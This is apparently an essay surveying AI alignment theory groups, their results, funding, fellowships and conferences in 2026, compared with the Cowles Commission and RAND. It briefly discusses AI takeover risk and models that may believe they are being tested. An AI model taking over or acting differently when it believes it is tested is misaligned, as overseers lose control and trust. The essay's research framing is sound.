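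A network could track the many parts of the real world together or separately. To test which it does, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes at once. They gave each combination of outputs its own symbol, 432 in all, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Each process had a three-dimensional state, so tracking every combination together would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10.

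During training, the activations settled into about 10 dimensions, which accounted for 95% of their variation. Joint tracking would have needed 135 dimensions to account for as much. The main network's internal state had only 120 numbers, too few for 135 dimensions, but a larger network with 480 gave similar results. In another experiment, the processes affected one another in ways that made separate tracking inaccurate. The network still began by tracking them separately and used more dimensions only later.

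These predictions are unusually sharp for a theory of neural networks, and they could easily have been wrong. But finding a pattern in a network does not prove that the network uses it. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using two agents that respond to each other's actions. They trained a transformer on records of the interaction and found its beliefs about each agent in a separate part of its activations. They then replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different record. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should be if the new belief were true. The method did not work for every process they tried.

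Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any pair of sequences could have come from two agents responding to each other. So a good fit is no evidence that two agents exist, just as a record of wheat prices and quantities can fit several pairs of supply and demand curves.

The hardest step is moving from invented machines to ordinary text, whose hidden process nobody knows. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for similar patterns in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with about nine billion parameters, and found 13 candidates. This result is encouraging but preliminary, and it comes from only one model. If such patterns prove reliable, a developer might one day be able to read a model's beliefs about its situation, including any belief that it is being tested.

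### Agent foundations after MIRI

Even before MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024, much of this work was done outside MIRI. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a survey of research agendas, lists ten papers on agent foundations, four on tiling, and ten on natural abstractions, the study of how different minds come to share concepts. It lists six more under the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of both people and AI systems that defines what it means for them to be aligned.

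One of the clearest results is about concepts. If an AI divides up the world differently from a person, an instruction such as "don't harm the dog" may not correspond to anything in the AI's picture of the world. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work as a pair, asked when one mind's concepts must translate into another's. Let X and Y be two bodies of evidence, such as two long series of tosses of the same bent coin. Suppose that

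- the first mind has a concept M that explains everything X and Y have in common, so that X and Y are independent for anyone who knows M
- the second mind has a concept R that one can work out from X alone, and also from Y alone.

Then anyone who knows M can work out R. The proof is short. Given M, the value of R worked out from X is independent of the value worked out from Y. But the two values are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so R is fixed once M is known. In the example, M and R could both be the coin's bias. Two series of tosses reveal the bias only approximately, but the theorem also has an approximate version.

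The theorem applies to any two minds, however they work inside, provided they agree on how probable the evidence is. It does not establish which everyday concepts meet its conditions. "Dog" probably comes close, since one can recognise a dog from its bark or its shape, but it is much less certain that "harm" does.

In 2026 several of the independent researchers again joined a larger organisation. Gillen announced the new five-person team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The other members are Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Three of the five had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, and the team intends to continue in the spirit of that work. It is currently working on concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory.

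Another new group, AIXI Labs, takes its name from AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction to pursue reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is simple enough that researchers can prove things about it. The founders want to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop ways to make it safer.

### How the groups choose their problems

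ARC works backwards from a property people want trained systems to have, a very low probability of catastrophe. This gives it a clear measure of success: whether its methods can beat sampling. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC previously had no set benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough. The Cowles economists learned a lot from a similar test, when Christ compared their model with a forecast of no change. But the property ARC wants is so hard to establish that, for now, ARC has to work on networks without learned structure.

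Timaeus and Simplex borrowed their mathematics from other fields, so they could start with existing theorems and test them within a year or two. This partly explains why they have more experiments to report. Principia, a new group in London under Andrew Saxe, also builds on existing science, using theoretical models of how networks learn and generalise. The danger is that researchers will study whatever their tools can measure. RAND's mathematicians took up game theory, which was new and elegant, but found it more useful for analysing duels than wars.

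Researchers who start with an ideal agent can prove results that don't depend on how anyone builds AI. If companies replaced today's networks with something else, much of ARC's and Timaeus's work would no longer apply, but the theorem about concepts would still hold. However, researchers who start with an ideal agent have no benchmark comparable to beating sampling, so they have to rely on their own sense of what is confusing. Gillen regards curiosity as a safeguard because people who care only about usefulness tend to drift away from the most confusing problems. That may be true, but MIRI's researchers were curious too, so curiosity may not be enough.

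These approaches may not stay separate. For example, in debate, a proposed safety method, two AI systems argue and a person judges which is right. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy, but that is useless if ordinary training never finds it. Resolution hopes learning theory can predict which strategies training will find.

### The distance from deployed systems

The most serious objection to this work is that none of it yet constrains a system that people use. Resolution's founders largely accept this, writing that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has affected how companies build their most advanced models.

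Resolution's founders blame scale more than theory, and plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and have AI do much of the research. AI systems have recently become good at programming and mathematics, and settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture shortly before Resolution launched. Resolution argues that theory makes such automation safer, because a proof can expose a mistake that an experiment would miss. But its founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI does not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

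They aim to prove that certain training methods are safe under simplifying assumptions, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not promise guarantees for real networks either. The plan is sensible, but its value depends on how badly the assumptions fail in practice, which the proofs cannot show.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) defends theory as a backup. He returned to lead ARC in 2026. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to have months or years to find a replacement during a crisis, so he wants to do some of the thinking now.

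ARC's plan rests on two bets: that everything a network does has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. Sceptics ask how an automatic search could determine which facts to explain by a general rule and which to list. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes the reply that the same argument would seem to rule out ordinary training. A network can't memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object, yet training somehow finds the general rule. The analogy is suggestive, but a network gets constant feedback on its predictions, and nobody has yet found an equally good signal for explanations.

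Christiano gives ARC about a 10% overall chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. These figures are guesses. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is easier to check. Friedman wanted the Cowles Commission to say in advance what would count as failure, and Christiano partly does this for ARC.

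Even if ARC developed methods that could estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train good behaviour, it would still need to define "catastrophe" and "good". *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

Gillen makes the most modest case for theory. He thinks his team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He still sees value in continuing, because the knowledge will be necessary if there is time to use it.

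## Funding, recruitment and meetings compared

In the summer of 2024 Abram Demski was asking readers to fund his research on agent foundations through Patreon. By late 2026 he was on Gillen's team at Resolution, which had received the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had doubted MIRI's agenda in 2016. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

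### The old budgets in 2026 dollars

The table converts old budgets into 2026 dollars by multiplying them by the consumer price index for 2026 and dividing by the index for the original year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles this index and sets average prices in 1982–84 at 100. The average for 2026 is not out yet, so the table uses a round estimate of 330. An error of five points would change the results by only 1.5%.

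| Budget | Index that year | Sum | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred Cowles's first offer, 1932: $12,000 | 13.7 | 12,000 × 330 ÷ 13.7 | $290,000 |
| Cowles Commission's whole income, 1939: $27,000 | 13.9 | 27,000 × 330 ÷ 13.9 | $640,000 |
| Cowles family's yearly contribution, 1947: $25,000 | 22.3 | 25,000 × 330 ÷ 22.3 | $370,000 |
| RAND, 1948: $3.5 million | 24.1 | 3.5 million × 330 ÷ 24.1 | $48 million |
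| RAND, 1962: $20 million | 30.2 | 20 million × 330 ÷ 30.2 | $219 million |

By this measure, Resolution's grant is worth a little over three years of RAND's 1948 budget, or 250 years of the Cowles Commission's 1939 income.

Adjusting the Commission's costs for inflation understates what it would cost today, because researchers' pay has risen faster than prices. Eight theorists, as many as the core team had in 1946, would cost $2 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each. That is several times the family's contribution in 2026 dollars, though the university and outside bodies also paid for some of the 1946 team. Even so, $2 million is a small sum in AI safety now.

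Resolution did not say how many years its grant should last. If the base had to support 60 people, the middle of its planned range, for three years, it would provide $600,000 per person per year. RAND had about $213,000 per employee in 1948, in 2026 dollars. Computing probably accounts for a good part of the difference, since Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the research and has to pay to run them as well as paying its staff.

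The other theory groups have had much less. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 on all its work, of which agent foundations was a part. Timaeus began in August 2023 with $143,000 for a planned six-month project. ARC's current budget is unclear. Christiano expects it to grow rapidly, but he gave no figures in *Returning to ARC*.

### Who pays for alignment theory

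*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, collects rough figures for the main funders. Many of the figures are best guesses from public statements, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
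| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving provided 74% of the 2025 total and will probably provide 57% of the 2026 total, a smaller share even though its giving has more than doubled. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure for 2025, $351 million for technical safety, security and training new people. The same programme committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

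These totals cover all of AI safety, and the funders do not report theory separately. Most of the money goes to other work, such as testing models, security and policy. Spending on theory can only be estimated by adding up individual grants, which gives an incomplete figure. Apart from Resolution's, the larger grants include $10 million for a new mathematical institute and $1.65 million for research led by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (listed in Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*).

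Governments also pay for some theory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of companies, foundations and public agencies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the coalition has £27 million and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the same gift at $7.5 million, and at that exchange rate the whole fund is worth about $36 million. That is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving promised Resolution, and the Alignment Project divided it among 60 teams. A smaller British scheme, ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, supports 15 projects with up to £500,000 each. (ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science.)

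The government money may be less steady than it looks. When AISI announced the 60 projects, it promised to open another round in the summer. Its website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* adds that other academic grants will follow. Members of the team that ran the project have since helped to found Resolution, but it is unclear whether this is related to the change in plans.

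### How long the money lasts

Theory takes time to develop. The Cowles team published its main book seven years after Marschak arrived, but few grants for alignment theory last half that long.

| Recipient | Main source of money | Length of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cowles Commission, 1940s | Cowles family | Yearly donations; in 1944, an informal promise for five years |
| RAND, from 1946 | Air Force | A "continuing program", which lasted 30 years under its first name |
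| Resolution | Coefficient Giving, the sole funder at first | Not announced |
| Scott Aaronson's group | Coefficient Giving | 3 years |
| Vanessa Kosoy's team | British public money and Coefficient Giving | To about the end of 2027 |
| Alignment Project grants | The coalition | Usually 6 to 24 months |

The entry for Kosoy comes from ALTER (2026), the Israeli non-profit that pays her salary. The Alignment Project's entry comes from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), which recommends only four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly. Applicants were supposed to start within two weeks of signing. At a webinar, one applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit, so hiring would use up part of an already short project. An existing team can manage with a six-month grant, but such a short grant is awkward for building a new team.

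Some recent grants have been longer and less restricted. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two awards in January 2025, together worth $1,557,000, for operating expenses. Timaeus could spend this core funding as its research developed. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. With grants of this length, an institute that plans seven years ahead would still have to raise money at least twice more.

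The Cowles family, the Air Force and Coefficient Giving each supplied most or all of an institute's money. Coefficient Giving itself depends mainly on one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. Unlike in the time of Cowles and early RAND, the same patron now supports many of the institutes. Alfred Cowles could have lost interest in economics with little effect on RAND. But if Coefficient Giving lost interest in alignment theory, Resolution, Aaronson's group and part of Kosoy's team would all have to look for money at the same time, and many of the people they might ask are used to following its lead.

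Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results. Its grant also includes a small budget for funding other groups. This would give theorists another place to apply, though the money would still come from the same donor.

### Complaints about how funders decide

Manifund, a website through which donors and chosen "regrantors" support projects, complains that funders wait for one another, each hoping to save its own money by letting somebody else pay. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls this "funder chicken" and gives Timaeus as an example of what early money can do. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) followed with $455,000 that autumn. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, says the first gift let them start months earlier.

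Manifund then asks what the early gifts would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. It later merged into Resolution. Suppose it deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. Manifund's $143,000 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all such grants.

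The point about timing is good, but the sum is a poor measure of value. It shows that early donors anticipated what Coefficient Giving would later want to support, but it doesn't measure whether the research makes AI safer. By that measure, a 1937 gift to Cowles would have looked like a bad investment in 1938, when the Rockefeller Foundation turned the Commission down. Manifund also has an obvious interest in the answer.

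A reader of the post suggested that when a large funder supports a project a small funder backed earlier, part of the large grant should repay the small funder. Small funders currently have a reason to hold off on projects they expect others to like, and the prospect of repayment would give them a reason to back those projects. SFF already runs a version of this, with "speculation grants" that its main round can repay.

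Coefficient Giving has responded to complaints about delay by speeding up. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its investigator. Resolution waited six weeks between the first conversation and confirmation, and the $10 million for the mathematical institute took 12 days. *The Alignment Project* gives that project's official timetable, which allowed 14 to 16 weeks between opening for applications and making decisions. Coefficient Giving argues that an organisation needs time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years. That seems right if powerful AI is close. But $160 million is a lot to commit in six weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much of the case anyone checked.

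Rejected applicants, mostly people who work on AI policy, have objected that the large private funders turn proposals down without giving scores or explaining how they weighed their criteria. They want written rubrics, as many ordinary foundations have. Grant-makers reply that applicants would learn to satisfy the rubric, and that nobody can estimate the benefits of such work well enough to put numbers on them.

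For theory, the grant-makers' case is slightly stronger. The Alignment Project did assess applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the ability of the team, and a board moderated the expert reviewers' scores. Haavelmo's essay might have scored badly on actionability in 1941. A funder could still ask applicants to say in advance what would count as failure, as Friedman wanted the Commission to do.

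### Fellowships as the way in

Marschak found recruits for Cowles through letters, dinners and Wald's recommendations. At RAND, staff recommended their friends. Most newcomers to alignment now apply to a fellowship, and several programmes look for mathematicians in particular.

| Programme | Length | Intake | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | About 120 in each cohort | A mentor; $5,000 a month; housing, meals, travel and computing |
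| Iliad Fellowship | 3 months | Unclear | A mentor in applied mathematics for alignment |
| Iliad Intensive | 3 or 4 weeks | Unclear | Lectures that cover the whole field |
| Fields Institute with Principles of Intelligence | 2 years | Unclear | A postdoctoral post in mathematics for AI safety |
| Anthropic's fellows programme | 4 months | Unclear | A mentor; $3,850 a week; computing |
| Cowles fellowships, 1938 | Priced by the year | Two new fellows that year | $1,000 a year, or about $23,000 in 2026 dollars |

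MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is by far the largest fellowship program for which there are figures. It began running three cohorts a year in 2026. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows a year, more than RAND's entire staff in 1948. But MATS also covers security, governance and biosecurity, and its totals do not show how many fellows work on theory. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes some of the fellows. MATS's page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists two ARC researchers as mentors, including Jacob Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory and used to work at OpenAI.

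Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs programmes that are closer to what the theory groups need. It chooses applicants by their estimated mathematical strength and does not expect them to know the field. Several of its Intensives overlap with the longer Fellowship in the same London building, so fellows can drop in on the lectures. The Centre for Mathematical AI at the Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto, advertises postdoctoral posts that are unusual because they last long enough for someone to finish a hard piece of mathematics. The institute's partner, Principles of Intelligence, works on AI safety.

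Ten weeks is long enough to find out whether a person and a subject suit each other, but hardly long enough to produce theory. Wald, who needed no training, stayed in Colorado for only a few months in 1938, and what mattered was that he kept in touch with the group for years afterwards.

MATS reported in 2026 that it had trained 446 fellows in four years. About 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and MATS says around 10% have helped found organisations, including Timaeus and Simplex. If the programme helped produce two of the main theory groups, that is a good result. The percentages are less certain. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, warns that the 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and people who had drifted out of the field had little reason to answer.

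MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI, METR, Redwood and Apollo among the employers of its alumni. In a 2024 analysis of alumni who had finished the full programme, MATS found only three who reported jobs that make AI more capable, and even these are hard to classify. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was helping start-ups that aim to improve safety. No one seems to have made a similar count for theorists alone, so the share who stay with theory is unknown.

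### The pull of the AI companies

Cowles could hire cheaply because many of its recruits had few other offers. War and persecution had driven Marschak, Hurwicz and Wald out of their countries or careers, and American universities had little demand for mathematical economists. Today, a good theorist interested in alignment can usually earn much more at an AI company than at an institute.

The gap appears even in training programmes. Almeida (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* that Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, a rate of about $200,000 a year. MATS pays at a rate of $60,000 a year, though it also covers housing, meals and travel. In 1938 Cowles suggested a salary of $8,000 to Marschak, one of the leading econometricians in the world. That is about $187,000 in 2026 dollars (8,000 × 330 ÷ 14.1), slightly less than the rate Anthropic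 pays its trainees.

Resolution pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits but does not try to match the equity a leading AI developer can offer. It has other attractions for theorists. Its founders argue that people at AI companies tend to get drawn into urgent work on the next model, and that most safety research there has narrowed to a few, mainly experimental, approaches. They also want to be free to "yell" if they find only obstacles.

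That argument will persuade some people, but even a mathematician who could work almost anywhere may choose a company. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in July 2026. Within about a week, BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he would join OpenAI because he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. The Cowles Commission also lost people to richer employers, but those employers were universities, where the economists kept publishing and could teach the Commission's methods to students. A theorist who joins an AI company may have more influence on real systems but less freedom to publish.

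Resolution is also hiring at a different career stage. RAND's managers wanted people aged 25 to 35, and Marschak took on a 17-year-old. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and does not currently plan to recruit beginners who need much mentoring. Its founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce, that hiring them may take them from other groups, and that their policy could mean fewer openings for younger ones. They have asked for ideas about something like postdoctoral posts.

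The policy makes sense for an organisation that needs results quickly, especially if AI systems can do the work that assistants used to do. But it would be a mistake for the field as a whole, because it could exclude people like Arrow, whom Cowles hired before he had made his name.

### Senior visitors

RAND got much of its best mathematics from consultants who kept their university posts and came for the summer. The nearest equivalent in alignment is the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models. The institute's scientific director is Tsimerman, who is on leave from the University of Toronto. The institute received $10 million after 12 days, or about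 $330,000 per place if the money paid for a single semester with all 30 places filled.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute tried a shorter version in November and December 2025, when mathematicians who wanted to contribute but did not know where to begin could spend six weeks there (*Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*). ARC also has occasional visitors. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit, at a physicist's invitation, by someone who had been curious for years about ARC's unusually abstract approach. Bellman needed two summers at RAND before he gave up a tenured job, so two weeks may be enough to interest a visitor but are probably too few to recruit one.

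The Alignment Project funds senior academics without requiring them to move. Its grantees include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They plan to apply these tools to AI systems, including to decide what a system should remember and what it should forget. This problem is new to economists because an AI, unlike a human employee, can be made to forget something. RAND used to get much the same sort of work from its consultants, though Bergemann and Morris won't have chance meetings with AI researchers in a courtyard.

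### Conferences

The alignment theorists have regular conferences, and these are not much shorter than the most productive ones of the 1940s.

| Meeting | Length | People | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowles summer conferences, 1930s | Nearly all of July | Over 100 visitors in 1939 | Half a day for each paper |
| Cowles staff meetings, 1940s | Twice a week | Seldom more than 10 | One or two draft papers, with minutes |
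| Cowles conference, June 1949 | 5 days | About 50 | 34 papers, with drafts sent out beforehand |
| RAND, around 1950 | Every working day | Staff and summer consultants | Open doors and informal visits |
| Agent Foundations, March 2026 | 5 days | About 35 | Mathematical research on agents |
| ILIAD, August 2026 | 5 days | 150 to 200 planned | Participants propose and lead sessions |

Agent Foundations 2026, which Iliad organised at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was the third in its series. It was similar in size and length to the 1949 conference on allocation, but Koopmans had a contract that required the meeting, a subject narrow enough for the papers to bear on one another, and a volume to edit. The 2026 meeting was a general one on agency, which is a wider subject, and it is too soon to know what it will lead to.

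The ILIAD conference is much bigger. Iliad announced that tickets were free and that people could apply for help with travel and lodging. Its topics included singular learning theory, agent foundations, computational mechanics and debate, so someone from ARC could hear about Timaeus's methods and be asked awkward questions about ARC's own. Anyone attending can run a session, so a newcomer with a good idea does not need a committee's approval. The drawback is that nobody has to prepare a paper. The half-day papers and published summaries of the Cowles summers must have made it harder to get away with a vague idea.

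No alignment meeting in the table lasts close to a month. The Sydney programme and the semester for mathematicians are longer, but they exist mainly to bring new people in. Established theorists have no regular summer meeting where they spend several weeks on one another's problems, though grants of this size could easily pay for one.

### Shared buildings and public forums

Much of the contact between groups depends on a few places. Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, hosted ILIAD 2026, and Iliad scheduled its August Intensive there immediately afterwards. Iliad's autumn programmes were at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London. MATS also works mainly in Berkeley and London. ARC is in Berkeley, and Resolution has its main base there.

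Resolution's founders think science moves fastest when very good researchers work in the same building and talk regularly, an idea Williams would have recognised when he planned RAND's courtyards. If separate groups share their ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have six chances to learn from one another. The Cowles team had that many chances in three weeks of staff meetings.

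The comparison is a little unfair, because theorists in different groups can talk between conferences. Resolution will not have everyone in one place either, since some of its researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It also intends to give each research director considerable freedom over hiring and direction, to keep the advantages of small teams. It is hard to predict whether those teams will read one another's drafts. RAND also had separate departments, but it required people to come to the office.

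Alignment theorists post drafts, plans and objections on public websites, mainly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and strangers reply. Neither older institute had this kind of meeting. In one exchange, Christiano wrote that existing methods might break down, and a reader objected that they had already failed, since current models are not aligned. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. This cleared up most of the confusion for the reader, who then raised the better objection that most so-called alignment techniques are just ordinary training with rewards.

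Anyone can read an exchange on an online forum. At Cowles, only the people in the room and a few correspondents could have followed it, and at RAND it might have been secret. People can also take part without a post, a clearance or money for travel, which would have helped Wald when he was in Vienna. But a forum works best for arguments that a reader can grasp in one sitting. Few strangers will check a long proof without pay, and no one has to return a week later to see whether an error has been fixed. The Cowles minutes record this kind of repeated checking in detail. Alignment groups generally do not publish minutes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it they do.

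## Why the institutes worked, and whether the same causes hold today

Repeatedly checking drafts probably helped the Cowles Commission, but historians and former staff usually give other reasons for the two institutes' success. Rescher thinks RAND did well because it hired gifted young people and left them alone. *The Flaring of Intellectual Outliers* (Augier, March and Marshall, 2015) looks at how RAND attracted and sheltered unusual people. Düppe and Weintraub credit a shared mathematical method, and the historian Philip Mirowski credits the military. Luck must have mattered too, since war and persecution sent many of Europe's best mathematicians to the United States.

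All of these explanations could be partly true. Two comparisons help to tell them apart: Cowles before and after Marschak took over in 1943, and RAND with the institutes that copied it.

### Young talent and shelter for unusual people

Rescher counts four Nobel prize winners, five assistant secretaries of defense and a president of the University of California among the products of RAND's first decade. He believes that freedom from managers motivated the staff far more than anyone could have expected. Augier and colleagues, who used RAND's archives and interviews, name five causes:

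- People at RAND believed that fundamental research would lead to practical ideas.
- They felt that the work was urgent and were optimistic about it.
- RAND looked for ambitious people who defied convention.
- Researchers recruited clever people they already knew.
- RAND mixed different kinds of people and ideas.

Hounshell agrees that RAND's researchers felt a sense of urgency. Many thought they were there to save the human race, and the more fervently they believed this, the more independent they became.

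Augier and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the good period ended. Success made people at RAND confident, so they repeated what had worked. It also made RAND grow. As Lee summarises the argument, the staff became too numerous to mix freely, administrators and committees multiplied, and RAND began to hire people who cared more about pay and careers than about research. One of several remedies Augier and colleagues suggest is to give researchers false information about how likely new ideas are to succeed. This would be an odd choice for an institute for alignment theory, but it could work, because an honest estimate might discourage people from trying ideas that usually fail but are occasionally very valuable.

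Rescher and Marshall both worked at RAND, so they may have been inclined to credit its people and habits for its success. Talent and freedom were not enough at Cowles in the late 1930s. Wald and the other fellows were gifted and could choose their own subjects, but Cowles produced little lasting theory while it was in Colorado.

RAND's results were uneven. In early 1949 its electronics department had more of the research budget than mathematics and economics combined, yet Hounshell finds that it never distinguished itself as much as some other departments. It spent most of its money on contracts with electronics firms, so much of the work took place far from RAND's open doors, which supports Rescher. But the nuclear physicists, who had Edward Teller and other eminent scientists as consultants, worked on a nuclear-powered bomber called the Percojet, whose radiation would probably have killed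 the pilots before they reached the target.

Even a complete explanation of how RAND attracted talented people would not show whether the country gained from their working there. Coyne and Bills point out that the same people might have done something more productive elsewhere.

### RAND's imitators

The other armed services soon wanted institutes like RAND. Hounshell quotes a list of the institutes that resulted, including the three in the table below, and judges that none of RAND's imitators matched its production of new knowledge. The figures come from *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), a paper by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

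| Institute | Founded | Main work | Staff in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1946 | Studies and analysis | 1,100 |
| Center for Naval Analyses | 1942, as a wartime research group | Studies and analysis | 500 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 1956 | Mostly studies and analysis | 800 |
| MITRE's defence research centre | 1958 | Systems engineering | 3,700 |

The Center for Naval Analyses and MITRE's centre are imperfect copies of RAND to learn from, because the first grew out of a group older than RAND and the second mainly does engineering. The Office of Technology Assessment counts more than 70 military research centres between the start of the Second World War and 1991. Many were laboratories that never tried to produce general theory, so it would be unfair to conclude that only one in 70 succeeded.

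Hounshell thinks RAND did better because of when and how the Air Force created it, and because its researchers valued independence from the beginning. The timing probably mattered a great deal. RAND's methods were new in the 1940s, and few other people could use them. Once universities taught them, private companies could offer the government similar services. An institute founded in the late 1950s therefore had more competitors and fewer obvious discoveries left to make.

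Rescher, however, complains that few organisations have followed RAND's recipe. He and Hounshell probably have different things in mind. The armed services copied RAND's legal form, a private non-profit with a long government contract, but that is much easier to copy than a patron's patience. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a lasting conflict between centres that wanted free research and sponsors that wanted immediately useful results. If RAND's imitators had less freedom, their weaker record supports Rescher and Augier. But most of them also started later, so the comparison cannot show how much the freedom mattered.

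### A common problem and a common method

Cowles offers a cleaner comparison, because several things stayed much the same when Marschak arrived.

| | Cowles, 1932 to 1942 | Cowles, 1943 to 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $27,000 in 1939 | $20,000 to $25,000 a year from the family, plus outside help with salaries |
| Gifted young researchers | A few, some only briefly | Several |
| European émigrés | Yes | Yes |
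| Contract with RAND | No | No |
| Research director | Several, with a gap of two years | Marschak, until 1948 |
| Common problem | No | How to estimate relations that hold at the same time |

The largest changes are in the last two rows. The move to Chicago cannot explain the improvement by itself, because the Commission spent more than three years there before Marschak came and still had no common problem, although the war disrupted part of that time. The programme's effect is harder to separate from Marschak's own, because he was an unusually good recruiter. A common problem was also much more useful by then, because Marschak could build on Haavelmo's probability approach to solve it. That approach did not exist when Frisch asked for a common programme in 1937.

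Düppe and Weintraub write mainly about the next period, under Koopmans. By 1949 the people around Cowles were asking different questions, about Air Force supplies, new technology and prices in a planned economy, but they used the same mathematics and expected the same standard of proof. Düppe and Weintraub argue that this allowed them to work together without first agreeing on what economics was or what their results were for. A mathematician, Morton Slater, refereed most of the papers for the 1949 conference. Nobody there set out to transform economics, and at least half of the Econometric Society's members could not have followed the work.

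A shared method has drawbacks. In 1953 Morgenstern, who had warned the conference about bad data, wanted the Econometric Society to choose only Fellows who had worked with actual data. Marschak answered that this would exclude von Neumann. Martin Shubik thought the elegant link between game theory and linear programming had held game theory back. For years, operations research textbooks treated the two as one subject, and economics textbooks had almost nothing on game theory.

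The explanation suits Cowles better than RAND, whose engineers, logicians and economists never shared one method.

### The military's influence

Mirowski points out that the armed forces paid for some of this research. He also calls RAND the primary intellectual influence on Cowles in the 1950s and, through Cowles, the inspiration for much of the mathematics in post-war economics.

Düppe and Weintraub reply that RAND had no interest in the future of economics as a discipline. If RAND had been the main influence, they argue, its tools would have spread through many subjects without transforming economic theory. They also name Cowles researchers who had nothing to do with RAND, including Debreu, who was not an American citizen and later said he didn't know which of his colleagues went to RAND in the summer.

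This reply is good on ideas but weaker on money. The Office of Naval Research supported Morgenstern at Princeton and Arrow at Stanford, and it funded most American research in mathematics until the National Science Foundation began in 1950. A mathematician could avoid RAND and still depend on military funding. Koopmans wrote that government agencies had so far given the study of resource allocation more sympathetic support than private industry had.

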